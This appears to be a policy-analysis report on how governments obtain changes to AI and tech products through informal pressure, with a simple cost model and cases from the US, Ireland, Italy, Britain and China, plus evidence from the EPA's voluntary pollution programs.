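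A simple extension of Segerson and Miceli's condition brings in rivals and the benefits of cooperation. A company accepts a request if

C + (1 − q)M ≤ pS + B

- C is the direct cost of doing what officials ask, such as revenue lost to a delay.
- q is the chance that officials hold rivals to the same terms, and M is what the company loses to those rivals if officials don't.
- p is the chance of formal action after a refusal, and S is what that action would cost the company.
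- B is any benefit from good relations with the government.

In an invented example, C = 40, M = 100, S = 400 and B = 0, all in millions of dollars, while q = 0.5 and p = 0.3. The left side is 40 + 50 = 90 and the right side is 120, so the company accepts. If p falls to 0.2, the right side falls to 80 and the company refuses. The company's answer changes when the chance of formal action is 22.5%, so a fairly small change in its estimate of that chance can reverse its decision.

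Officials could get the company to agree again without threatening anything more. With p still at 0.2, raising q from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the left side to 80, which is just low enough for the company to accept. Equal treatment can therefore partly substitute for a threat, provided companies can see it. A developer that doesn't know what officials asked of its competitors has to guess at q.

Strictly speaking, p should be how much refusing raises the chance of formal action, since a company that agrees may face it too. Anthropic worked with government testers before it launched Fable 5 and still lost the model for almost three weeks. Suppose the company in the example faces a 10% chance of formal action even if it agrees. Refusing then adds only 20 percentage points, the right side drops from 120 to 80, and the company refuses. When a government acts against companies that cooperate, it therefore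 gives companies less reason to agree to its requests.

### Where the threat comes from

Export controls are now the most obvious threat to an American frontier developer. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a license for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has regularly sent such "is-informed" letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The government doesn't publish the letters, and broader public restrictions often follow them.

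Just Security considered this law the most likely basis for the June directive, which was far broader than the earlier letters. An official can issue such an order quickly and without giving public reasons, so it is a convenient backup if a company refuses a private request. A developer that can't check its users' nationality has to withdraw the model from everyone. A court might eventually overturn the order, but by then competitors may have caught up. Since June, every other developer has also known that the department is willing to use this power on an AI model.

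Officials also control government purchasing. A company that loses a contract ordinarily loses at most its value. Anthropic's July 2025 contract with the Pentagon was worth $200 million, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk put much more than that at stake.

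The dispute began over the terms on which the military could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept that language. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in Pentagon systems posed a significant supply-chain risk, and on March 6 the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days. These dates come from a later court opinion, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes.

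Hegseth used two laws against Anthropic and ordered military contractors to stop doing business with it. Trump banned the company's products across the government. Anthropic put the cost of the designation at billions of dollars in lost business and complained of damage to its reputation ahead of a planned stock market listing, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A company suing the government has an incentive to overestimate its losses, but even $2 billion would be ten times the value of the contract.

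Courts have since removed part of this leverage. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of the two designations and blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. The judge found that the administration had unconstitutionally punished the company for protected speech (CBS News, *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*). On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

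The appeals court's reasoning may matter more to other developers than Anthropic's loss. The majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude not to perform national security functions. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the industry association CCIA, argues that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Given that uncertainty, a cautious company will assume a higher p.

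The ruling may not last. On October 13, Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would likely rehear the case.

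In this dispute, the government was pressing a developer to loosen its safety limits. Officials can use the same leverage to get a company to accept a safety test or to drop a safeguard, depending on what they want at the time.

Investigations are another possible threat. They cost a company money and take up managers' time even if officials find no violation, and Kennedy mentioned several inquiries when he denounced the steel companies in 1962. But Axios's reports on the GPT-5.6 talks do not mention an investigation, so there is little evidence that fear of one influenced that release.

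Pending rules come closest to the threat in Segerson and Miceli's model. While the White House was drafting its executive order in spring 2026, Axios reported that AI labs saw a need to work with the government "to avoid more draconian steps".

However, a statute would also bind a company's rivals, so it would hurt the company's competitive position less than an order aimed at that company alone. Some developers may even prefer a statute to the present arrangement. Anthropic has asked for a statutory process for blocking unsafe releases, so the prospect of one is not much of a threat to it.

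### What a company gains by agreeing

A company can also benefit from cooperating. According to Axios, the leading labs wanted the government's help to get defensive cyber tools more quickly to the people who protect computer systems. A developer whose model can find software flaws benefits if defenders fix those flaws before attackers learn to use similar models.

The government may also have useful information about threats. Intelligence agencies may know which foreign groups are trying to steal or misuse a model, which a developer can't easily find out alone. It is unclear how much of this developers receive. Anthropic's published promises to the government mostly cover what the company will provide, such as early access to models and prompt reports of misuse.

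Agreeing can also let a company share the blame. If a model causes harm after government experts have tested it, the company can say that it did what officials asked. Officials have a reason to avoid sharing that blame. Axios reported that when the White House denied giving OpenAI a "green light", an official said that decisions on release "rest entirely with the companies". The more firmly the government holds to that position, the less a company's cooperation protects it from blame.

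A request can also justify a delay that some people inside the company already want. Safety staff who ask for two more weeks of testing have to argue against colleagues who worry about competitors. An official request gives them a reason that investors and customers are likely to accept, and if rivals receive the same request, the delay does little harm to the company's market position.

OpenAI may have been in roughly this situation with GPT-5.6. The company gave its own uncertainty about misuse as one reason for a phased release. According to Axios, it had expected that it might have to stagger the launch, but not that the government would approve each customer or limit the initial group to around 20 companies. The request therefore directly burdened OpenAI only to the extent that these limits were stricter than the ones it would have chosen itself.

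### How well the account fits

The inequality broadly predicts OpenAI's decision in June. Tom's Hardware reported that Lutnick warned Altman not to release GPT-5.6 without official approval. The warning came less than two weeks after the action against Anthropic, so it must have been easy to believe. OpenAI also had less to lose to its closest rival than usual by waiting, because Fable 5 was offline. It had reason to expect a short delay, too. It said the government supported its plans for a broader launch, barring any concerns from further testing.

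The action against Anthropic can't explain all of OpenAI's cooperation, though. OpenAI began previewing the model to the government about a month before the launch, and Altman discussed it at the White House in early June, before the directive. The directive better explains why OpenAI accepted such strict terms later that month. OpenAI might have shared the model early even without pressure, although the Pentagon had already shown in March that a refusal could harm a company.

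Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's demand is harder to explain. The company had a deadline and knew it was defying one of the government's largest departments. It may have underestimated the response, which Reuters called unprecedented. It may also have cared more about its restrictions on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance than about the money. Anthropic argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that such surveillance violates fundamental rights.

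Treating such convictions as a very large C would make the refusal fit the inequality. But if C can take whatever value fits the outcome, no single decision can prove the account wrong. The account is more useful for predicting how behavior changes, for example that companies will agree more often when their rivals face the same terms.

The inequality also treats each request as a separate event. A company that gives in shows officials that pressure works, and they may come back with a larger demand. Refusing can be worthwhile despite the immediate consequences if it discourages later requests. Officials may likewise punish one company partly to influence the others.

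Research on pollution supports the emphasis on threats. Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, cites several scholars who argue that voluntary approaches work best when backed by a strong regulatory threat. *Evaluating the role of voluntary programs vs. the threat of environmental regulation* found that the threat of regulation reduced emissions significantly and that voluntary commitments had little effect.

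### When evidence is enough

Sometimes officials can persuade a company without a threat by telling it something it doesn't know. If government testers show a developer an unknown way around its safeguards, the developer may fix the problem to avoid lawsuits, angry customers or public embarrassment. In the inequality, good evidence lowers C because a delay now prevents a loss later. If the evidence takes 15 off C in the earlier example, the left side falls from 90 to 75, and the company accepts even when p is only 0.2.

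CAISI's testing of GPT-5.6 is the nearest case in 2026, because the government's testers and OpenAI's experts could argue about the model's behavior. But OpenAI's wider launch was waiting on those talks, so it is impossible to say whether the findings alone would have persuaded the company to make the changes Altman mentioned.

The dispute over Fable 5 shows how persuasion can fail. Anthropic complained that the evidence was purely verbal, and the administration complained about the company's attitude. Both complaints may be fair. A developer can't easily assess a flaw that officials won't describe in detail, and officials may hesitate to share details that came from another company or from intelligence.

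Evidence also has less effect when the harm would fall on other people. A developer might accept that its model will help criminals attack hospitals and still expect to bear only a small part of the damage. Officials then need either a threat or managers who care about the hospitals.

### Promises in a race

A company that agrees to a request may still break its promise once a rival pulls ahead. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, using a simplified race between two developers. The winner takes a large prize. Safe development is slower and costs more, while unsafe development risks a disaster in which the developer loses everything it has gained.

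The right policy in this model depends on the risk. If unsafe development is v times as fast as safe development, the developers' individual interests conflict with their joint interest when the chance of disaster is between 1 − 1/v and 1 − 1/(3v). For v = 1.5, the value in the main simulations, that range is about 33% to 78%. Developers choose safety without being made to when the risk is above this range, and risk-taking is best for them as a group when it is below.

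Han and colleagues then let the developers agree, before the race starts, to act safely. The agreement takes effect only if both accept. A developer that declines can take risks without penalty, but if it agrees and then cheats, its partner or an outside institution can slow it down. In the simulated population, developers tend to copy the strategies that earn the most.

Inside the conflict range, being able to make such agreements reduced unsafe behavior, most clearly when punishing others also did substantial harm to the developer imposing the punishment. At lower levels of risk, punishing all unsafe development suppressed risk-taking that would have benefited the group when the punishment was effective and did little harm to the punisher. The agreements avoided this problem because developers that had never promised anything remained free to take those risks. When punishment was inefficient,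 some developers made the promise and ignored it.

A disaster in this model harms only the developer that took the risk, so "benefited" doesn't account for harm to the public. Han and colleagues can therefore class unsafe development as desirable even when the chance of disaster is 30%. Counting public harm would give a very different answer.

Anthropic's June 2026 undertakings resemble these agreements in that Lutnick reserved the right to restore the export controls if the company broke its promises. But those promises did not depend on a rival making the same ones, so the company could still fall behind by keeping them. Developers in the simulations can also tell when a partner has cheated, while a government would need testers or inspectors with access to the company to find out.

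## How regulators in Europe, Britain and China obtain changes to AI products

Ireland's Data Protection Commission often sees AI products before launch, so it can tell better than most regulators whether a company has changed its plans. Between 2021 and 2025 it dealt with companies over about 180 AI products and services (Data Protection Commission, 2026). The companies included Apple, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and X. A deputy commissioner told a conference that AI now accounts for a quarter of the commission's contacts with companies, and that 79% of those AI contacts concern generative products (Linkomies, *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*).

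Most of these contacts ended in recommendations. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes the process as voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. Officials try to influence a product's design before the company starts using personal data. They can back their advice with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which allows an authority to stop a company from using personal data and fine it up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover.

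### The usual course of private talks

Talks between a regulator and an AI company tend to go through similar stages, though some skip one or stop early.

- One side makes contact. A company may announce its plans, as Google did with Bard, or officials may write to a company after reading worrying news about it.
- Officials ask questions and request documents. The British data protection regulator's letter to Google about Bard in June 2023 followed earlier discussions, and the ICO made at least nine numbered requests in it. In Europe the main document is usually a data protection impact assessment, in which a company sets out the risks of its plans to people's privacy and how it will reduce them.
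- Officials state a concern, usually in private. They may also go public if the company is about to launch.
- Officials or the company propose a fix. In Ireland, 72% of the supervision team's decisions involved transparency, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*. The commission warned companies against privacy notices that are hard to find, for example.
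- The company makes the change, pauses its plans or gives an undertaking.
- Officials monitor the result, or the matter goes quiet. Outsiders often can't tell which has happened.

### Bard and Meta in Ireland

Bard's delay was short, probably because the commission mainly complained about missing paperwork, which Google could fix fairly easily. Akin Gump noted that when Bard launched, its European users could opt out of certain uses of their data.

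Google's informal talks with Ireland's Data Protection Commission were much faster than the later formal inquiry, but they covered less and did not settle whether PaLM 2, the model underneath Bard, complied with the law. The commission opened the inquiry in September 2024, more than a year after Bard's launch, to examine whether Google had protected users' privacy in developing PaLM 2. By then Google had largely replaced the model with Gemini, as GZERO Media's *Ireland sniffs around Google's AI models* pointed out.

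Meta's case took longer. In March 2024 the company told the commission that it planned to train its language model on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram in the EU. Training was due to start on June 26. The privacy group noyb objected that the training material could include personal information in breach of the GDPR. On June 14 Meta paused the plan and called the pause a "step backwards for European innovation", Silicon Republic reported.

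Irish and British regulators described Meta's pause of its plans to train generative AI differently on the same day. Ireland's Data Protection Commission welcomed a "decision by Meta" that followed intensive engagement (*The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI*, 2024). Britain's Information Commissioner's Office was pleased that Meta had responded to "our request to pause" (*Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI*, 2024). The British wording is more informative because it makes clear that officials had asked Meta to stop.

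Later that month, after the pause, Hamburg's data protection authority, HmbBfDI (2024), wrote that the legal basis for training AI on personal data was still unresolved. In September the Irish commission asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, for a formal opinion. The board issued general criteria in December. Meta then revised its proposal and planned to start training on May 27, 2025, eleven months later than originally intended.

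According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), Meta made several changes at officials' request. It gave users longer notice and a simpler objection form, which also worked inside its apps. It filtered the training data and the model's outputs, removed identifying details and updated its risk assessments. The commission required a report by October 2025 on how well these measures worked, but did not promise to publish it.

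The pressure delayed the training by about a year and gave users a better way to keep their posts out of the model. But Meta kept the main part of its March 2024 plan, which was to train on adults' public posts unless they objected. Shortly before the training began, a German consumer group asked a court in Cologne to stop it, and the court refused.

In Britain the pause was much shorter. Meta announced in September 2024 that it would resume its plan to train on British users' public posts, after making it easier to object. The ICO replied that it had not approved the plan and that Meta was responsible for complying with the law. The White House took a similar position on GPT-5.6 two years later. A regulator that asks for a pause and then declines to approve the restart can influence a company's timing without accepting responsibility for the outcome.

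### Grok and the Irish High Court

X was less cooperative. On May 7, 2024, it began using public posts by its European users to train Grok, a chatbot built by Musk's xAI. It didn't add a dedicated opt-out until mid-July, and some users didn't get the option immediately because of what X called a technical mistake.

The commission asked X to stop using the data or to postpone the next version of Grok, and said that X refused both requests. The commission then went to the Irish High Court, using an urgent power that no one had used before. The Journal's *X gives undertaking to High Court to temporarily cease processing data* describes the hearing on August 8. X's lawyer wanted more time to reply, called the proposed orders draconian, and said X had used less than 0.001% of European users' public posts for training. The judge was reluctant to grant a delay and said X would first have to give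 "a certain form of undertaking". X agreed to stop using the data the next morning at 10:30.

X agreed to the suspension only after the Data Protection Commission had taken it to court, though the title of the commission's announcement, *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024), makes the outcome sound friendlier. X also made its promise to a judge, so breaking it could have led to proceedings for contempt of court. Meta faced no comparable risk if it ended its pause early.

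On September 4, X agreed to keep to the undertaking permanently and the court struck out the case, according to the Data Protection Commission (2024). The undertaking covered only posts that X had processed between May 7 and August 1, and neither of the commission's statements mentions retraining or withdrawing a model already trained on them. It also didn't stop xAI from releasing the next version of Grok less than a week after the hearing. In April 2025 the commission opened a formal inquiry into X's use of European posts to train Grok.

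X gave way more easily in 2026 than in 2024. In November the commission asked it to stop training models on information about other people that its AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered. X confirmed suspending the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which relied on reporting by Politico. In the headline of a German account by Gerke, *Irische Datenschützer stoppen Grok-Training*, X "may not" use the data for now, although EconoTimes described a request. X may have learned from 2024 that this regulator was willing to go to court, or it may have cared less about this data.

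On December 4, 2026, the Data Protection Commission announced that several companies had committed not to train models on private messages that their AI agents could read, such as emails (*DPC statement on AI agents*, 2026). The companies had planned to do this, but the commission told them it would break the GDPR, and they made the commitment after some weeks of talks. The commission said it would take further action where necessary to make sure they kept it.

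If that account is right, these talks achieved more than those with Meta, because the companies gave up a source of training data altogether. But the regulator is the only source of evidence, and it did not name the companies or publish their commitments. To dispute the account, a company would have to identify itself.

### Italy starts with an order

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, reversed the usual sequence with ChatGPT by starting with an order. On March 30, 2023, it told OpenAI to stop using the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it and did not check users' ages. Ten days earlier, a bug had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and had 20 days to tell the authority what it would do about these problems.

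Negotiations came next. Altman joined a video call with the authority on April 5, and OpenAI sent proposals soon afterwards. About a week later the Garante published a list of conditions, most with a deadline of April 30:

- OpenAI had to explain on its website how it used personal data to train its models.
- It had to let people object to that use and ask for corrections or deletion.
- It had to stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training.
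- It had to add an age check at sign-up, with a plan for a stronger system to follow.

OpenAI restored the service on April 28, after about four weeks. By then it had added a form for objecting to training and a screen on which Italian users confirmed their age.

The Garante had more reason than the Irish commission to start with an order. ChatGPT had been available in Italy for months, whereas Bard had not yet launched in the EU, so the Irish commission could still protect people by asking for a delay. OpenAI also had no main establishment in the EU in early 2023, which left each national authority free to act alone. But the order meant that Italians lost a popular service for a month over problems that OpenAI partly fixed with notices and forms.

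Despite the negotiated fixes, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024 for its earlier conduct and ordered it to run a public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and challenged it in court. The company had by then set up a European base in Dublin, and the Garante passed the file to the Irish commission, which now leads oversight of OpenAI's privacy compliance in the EU.

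The Garante has used the same approach since. In January 2025 it asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected. The companies behind the chatbot replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante found this answer wholly inadequate and ordered them to stop using Italians' data. The order came within days of the questions, without the long exchange of drafts that Meta had with the Irish commission.

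### Britain's access to models by agreement

Britain's AI Security Institute has much less formal power than either authority. It cannot demand a model, delay a release or impose a fine, and no law obliges a developer to work with it. Its access depends on companies' promises. The first came in June 2023, when the government announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give it early or priority access to their models. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, a larger group of companies supported government testing of new models before and after release.

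The promises were vague about when access would start and how much of a model testers would see. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading companies had not given the institute access before release, with Google DeepMind the partial exception. Part of the difficulty was practical, since developers often finish a model only shortly before launch. They may also hesitate to give outsiders a version without the usual safeguards, though that version best shows what the model can do.

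Access improved later that year. The institute and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, shared the findings with the developers and published reports on both models. The institute doesn't certify models as safe, and developers decide what to do with the results. Companies can therefore agree to testing more easily, since a bad result doesn't automatically delay a launch. The government has also signed memoranda of understanding with leading developers that set out voluntary cooperation.

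By June 2026 the arrangement was routine enough for Anthropic to include the institute among those who tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The company had reason to agree, because the institute's staff have skills and security clearances that most private testers lack, and a developer can tell customers that government experts have examined its model. The threat of legislation is a weaker incentive. The Labour government elected in 2024 had promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but Parliament had passed no such law by late 2026.

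Because the access depends on agreement, Britain could also lose it if Washington's unpublished framework bars American developers from sharing models with other governments. Britain would then have no legal claim against the companies or the United States.

### X and Grok's sexualised images

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, has formal powers over X under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to deal with illegal content and lets Ofcom demand information from them. Ofcom can fine a platform up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue and, in the most serious cases, ask a court to disrupt its business, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications determined xAI out of jurisdiction for investigation into X*.

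In early January 2026, people were using Grok's account on X to make sexualised images of real women and children. Ofcom (2026) contacted X on January 5 and gave it a chance to explain. X replied by January 9, and the informal stage ended after a week when Ofcom opened a formal investigation on January 12. Ofcom did not publish X's reply when it announced the investigation, and by the next day someone had filed a freedom of information request with Ofcom for a copy.

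Ministers also applied pressure. Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, called for swift action when reports of intimate deepfakes continued after xAI changed the tool, according to a government statement reposted in nen.press' *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*. Prime Minister Keir Starmer told Parliament that the government was "absolutely determined to take action" and that Ofcom had its full backing, as GB News' *Ofcom STILL investigating X's AI chatbot despite social media platform taking action* reported. Neither minister could fine X under the Act, but the government could propose new laws, and ministers' support made it more likely that Ofcom would use its existing powers.

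Around January 9, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could misuse the tool, but subscribers could still use it. Within days of Ofcom's formal step, X said it had stopped the account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. The restriction apparently applied to all users worldwide, according to The Media Leader's *Ofcom investigation 'remains ongoing' as X claims to have restricted Grok use*. X also promised to block users from generating such images where they are illegal.

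Kendall credited the Online Safety Act with giving Britain "the tools to hold X to account", according to City AM's *Liz Kendall welcomes X's Grok changes as Ofcom probe continues*. The timing partly supports this. But by then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and California's attorney general was investigating xAI. A worldwide change looks more like a response to pressure from several governments than to Ofcom alone, although the promised blocks in particular countries suggest that national laws mattered.

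Ofcom (2026) welcomed the changes X announced but kept its investigation open to find out what had gone wrong. In February it explained that the Act covers AI chatbots only in part, and it limited the investigation to X, leaving out xAI. X had thus restricted a chatbot whose developer was only partly subject to Ofcom's powers. In October, according to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom narrowed the case again, to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting. Nine months after X's announcement, Ofcom had still not decided whether the company broke the law.

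In May 2026, on a separate matter, Ofcom accepted X's public commitments on how the company would handle illegal hate and terrorist content reported by British users. X then submitted the first of its quarterly reports (Ofcom, 2026). In October, Ofcom acknowledged that X had become faster but said serious concerns remained, according to *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026). Regular reports let Ofcom see both the progress and the remaining gap, but X's January announcement about Grok came with no comparable reporting schedule.

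In September, Ofcom (2026) warned tech companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. The changes X had made under pressure in January thus became part of a wider set of demands on the industry.

### The Chinese summons

Chinese regulators have a recognized procedure for this kind of talk, the *yuetan*, usually translated as a summons or regulatory interview. Officials call in a company's managers, tell them what is wrong and require them to fix it. The practice already existed when the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, published rules in 2015 for summoning online news providers. Later laws extended similar powers well beyond news providers. The Cybersecurity Law of 2017 lets provincial and higher authorities summon the head of a network operator when they find a significant security risk, and requires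 the company to make the changes they ask for. Two laws of 2021, on data security and personal information, also provide for such interviews.

Under the 2015 rules, officials give notice of an interview's time, place and reason. At least two enforcement officers attend and keep a record. They explain the problem and set a deadline for fixing it, and they can publicize the outcome. A company that fails to comply faces warnings, fines, suspension of its service or the loss of its license, and repeated interviews can bring heavier penalties.

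A summons is less formal than a penalty, but a company summoned under the Cybersecurity Law has a legal duty to respond. The law also states the consequences of refusing, so they are clearer to a Chinese company than they were to OpenAI in June 2026.

Officials used the procedure on AI well before chatbots became popular. In September 2019 the industry ministry summoned the owner of Zao, a face-swapping app, over data security after users complained that its terms gave away the rights to their faces. In March 2021 the internet regulator and the police had 11 companies summoned, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, over voice-based social apps and deepfake technology. Officials told the companies to carry out security assessments and fix any risks they found.

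In July 2025 the Chinese regulator summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market, and to hand over documents. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. Within weeks, news outlets reported that officials were discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip. Nvidia's response evidently didn't settle the matter, but US restrictions on chip sales also gave China a separate reason to favor domestic suppliers.

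Since August 2023, China has required developers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before opening the services to the public. Officials therefore have less need to negotiate over a launch, and they use summonses to interviews more for services already running. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 raised the maximum fines, which makes ignoring an interview more expensive.

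Didi, a Chinese ride-hailing service, is the best-known case of a company going ahead despite official doubts. It listed in New York on June 30, 2021, and raised about $4.4 billion. The Wall Street Journal reported that weeks earlier, China's internet regulator had suggested that Didi delay the listing and urged it to examine its network security. Officials did not explicitly forbid the listing, and Didi apparently took this to mean it could proceed.

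On July 2, 2021, the regulator responded by opening a cybersecurity review and stopping Didi from registering new users. Two days later it ordered app stores to remove the company's main app. Didi announced in December that it would leave the New York exchange and did so in June 2022. The next month the regulator fined it 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, for illegally collecting personal data and other violations. The ban on registering new users lasted about 18 months, until January 2023.

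The regulator reported 16 separate violations, some going back years, and might have acted on them even without the listing. The speed of its first steps is stronger evidence than the fine that it was punishing the company for ignoring advice. In 2022 China also began requiring platforms with data on more than a million users to pass a security review before listing abroad, so they no longer had to guess whether a suggestion to wait was serious.

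### Comparing the cases

| Case | Formal power in reserve | What the company did | How long it lasted | What officials published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, Ireland, 2023 | Orders and fines under the GDPR | Postponed launch, added user controls | One-month delay | Brief statements |
| Meta, Ireland, 2024–25 | The same | Paused training, improved opt-out | Eleven-month delay | List of changes |
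| Grok training, Ireland, 2024 | The same, plus an urgent court order | Refused, then gave a court undertaking | Permanent, for three months of posts | Scope of the undertaking |
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | Already used | Blocked service, then met conditions | Four-week block | The order and the conditions |
| AI Security Institute | None | Gave access to models | Continuing, but companies can end it | Selected test results |
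| Grok images, Britain, 2026 | Fines, court-ordered disruption | Restricted image editing | No end date announced | Updates on the investigation |
| Nvidia, China, 2025 | Cybersecurity and data laws | Denied the alleged flaw | No known change to the chip | Notice of the summons |
| Didi, China, 2021 | Security review, app removal, fines | Listed anyway, later delisted | 18-month ban on new users | The penalties, but not the earlier advice |

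Formal power only partly explains these outcomes. The Irish commission had the same law behind it with Google, Meta and X, but Google and Meta paused when officials raised concerns, while the dispute with X went to court. X had already started using the data and was about to launch a new version of Grok, so stopping would have been harder for it than waiting a month was for Google. The British institute got access to models without any formal power, but it was asking for something that developers also found useful.

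X's 2024 undertaking was the most lasting promise and among the narrowest. X could keep it indefinitely because it covered a fixed set of old posts that became less useful every month. Meta's pause affected its plans for the whole EU, and Meta ended it as soon as it had a version of those plans that officials would tolerate. Officials will probably need more than a pause to get a lasting change to something a company values.

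Italy published its conditions before OpenAI had met them, so anyone could compare the demands with the restored service. In Ireland, the public learned of Meta's changes only after the company had agreed to them, and could not see which of the commission's recommendations Meta had rejected. Italy's success is therefore easier to verify, and Ireland's may look greater than it was.

The cases that became public are also unlikely to be typical. Officials, companies or journalists had a reason to talk about each of them, often because a launch was close or the two sides were in dispute. Most of the 180 products that passed through the Irish commission attracted no such attention. Many of the talks about those products may have produced useful fixes, and in others the company may have made only small changes, or none.

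## How well informal pressure has worked outside AI

Most private talks about AI leave no record that outsiders could use to measure their effect. The evidence is better in a few older industries, where officials counted what companies did after a request and researchers have had years to check the counts. The best data are on toxic pollution. Since 1987, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has collected yearly reports of toxic releases from factories, whether or not their owners had promised to pollute less.

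### Why the headline figures mislead

An agency that asks companies to improve usually reports how much they have improved since some earlier year. Harrison, in *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs*, treats this as the weakest of three tests. A better test compares the result with what the companies would have done anyway. The third compares it with what a binding rule would have achieved, which is even harder to estimate.

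Even the second test is difficult, because companies choose whether to join. Suppose ten factories already plan to cut pollution by 40% and ten others plan to cut it by 10%. If the first ten sign a pledge that changes nothing, their cuts will still be 30 percentage points larger than the others'. Asking the companies doesn't solve the problem, because a company that hopes to avoid regulation wants officials to believe it has done a lot and will keep doing it without a law.

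Selection can also hide a real effect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that companies may join a program because they find it hard to cut pollution and want to learn from others. Comparing members with non-members will then understate the program's effect. Companies that stay out may also clean up because they fear a law, which makes the gap between the two groups smaller than the true effect of the pressure.

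Reported reductions also depend on the starting year. A Canadian program called ARET, launched in 1994, let each facility choose a base year from the late 1980s onward, so a facility could pick a year in which it had polluted unusually heavily. By the end of 1998 participants had reported a 67% fall in toxic discharges, but about half of that fall came before the program existed.

Even an accurate count may measure the wrong thing. Harrison reports that the weight of on-site toxic releases in Canada's national inventory fell by 30% between 1993 and 1998. After she and a colleague adjusted the figures for each chemical's toxicity, they found a 9% increase.

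Many programs produce no usable data. In 1997 the European Commission examined 137 voluntary environmental agreements and found that 118 did not require companies to report their monitoring results. The programs that researchers can study are therefore probably better run than most.

### Toxic chemicals and the 33/50 program

In 1991 the EPA asked companies to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by the end of 1992 and by 50% by the end of 1995. It wrote first to the 600 largest emitters and later to thousands of other companies. In an early progress report, the EPA counted clear commitments from 236 of the 600. About 1,300 companies eventually joined, accounting for over 60% of the 1988 releases.

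The EPA's written terms required very little. A company could join by pledging any reduction it liked, and it faced no penalty for staying out or leaving later. Companies that joined got a certificate of appreciation and a mention in the agency's reports.

By the EPA's own count, the program was a clear success. Companies reached the 50% goal in 1994, a year early, and had cut releases by 55% by 1995. Harrison used the agency's figures to show how much of that fall the program could plausibly have caused.

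| Reductions counted | Share of 1988 releases |
|---|---|
| All reductions by 1995 | 55% |
| Only those after the program began | 40% |
| Only those by companies that joined | 27% |
| Only the amount by which joiners outdid non-joiners | 9% |

If the count starts from 1990 instead, the last figure is 11%. Harrison thinks the true effect was even smaller, because the companies that joined may already have been planning deeper cuts. The Montreal Protocol, an international treaty on the ozone layer, also restricted two of the 17 chemicals, and those two accounted for 27% of the reductions after 1990.

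The GAO, Congress's audit office, had raised similar doubts while the program was still running. Its report *Toxic Substances* (1994) found that about 40% of the reductions reported up to 1992 came before the program started and about 26% came from companies that never joined. Companies had also reported large reductions in chemicals that the EPA had not targeted, which suggests that something other than the program was reducing pollution in general.

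Early statistical work was more favorable. Khanna and Damon (1999) found that companies in the program cut their releases more than companies outside it, though by less than the EPA had hoped. Innes and Sam (2008) also found that pollution fell among companies that joined and that these companies expected regulators to scrutinize them less. The EPA had said that joining would bring no relief from normal enforcement. If companies didn't believe this, the program relied on a background threat that the agency had formally disclaimed.

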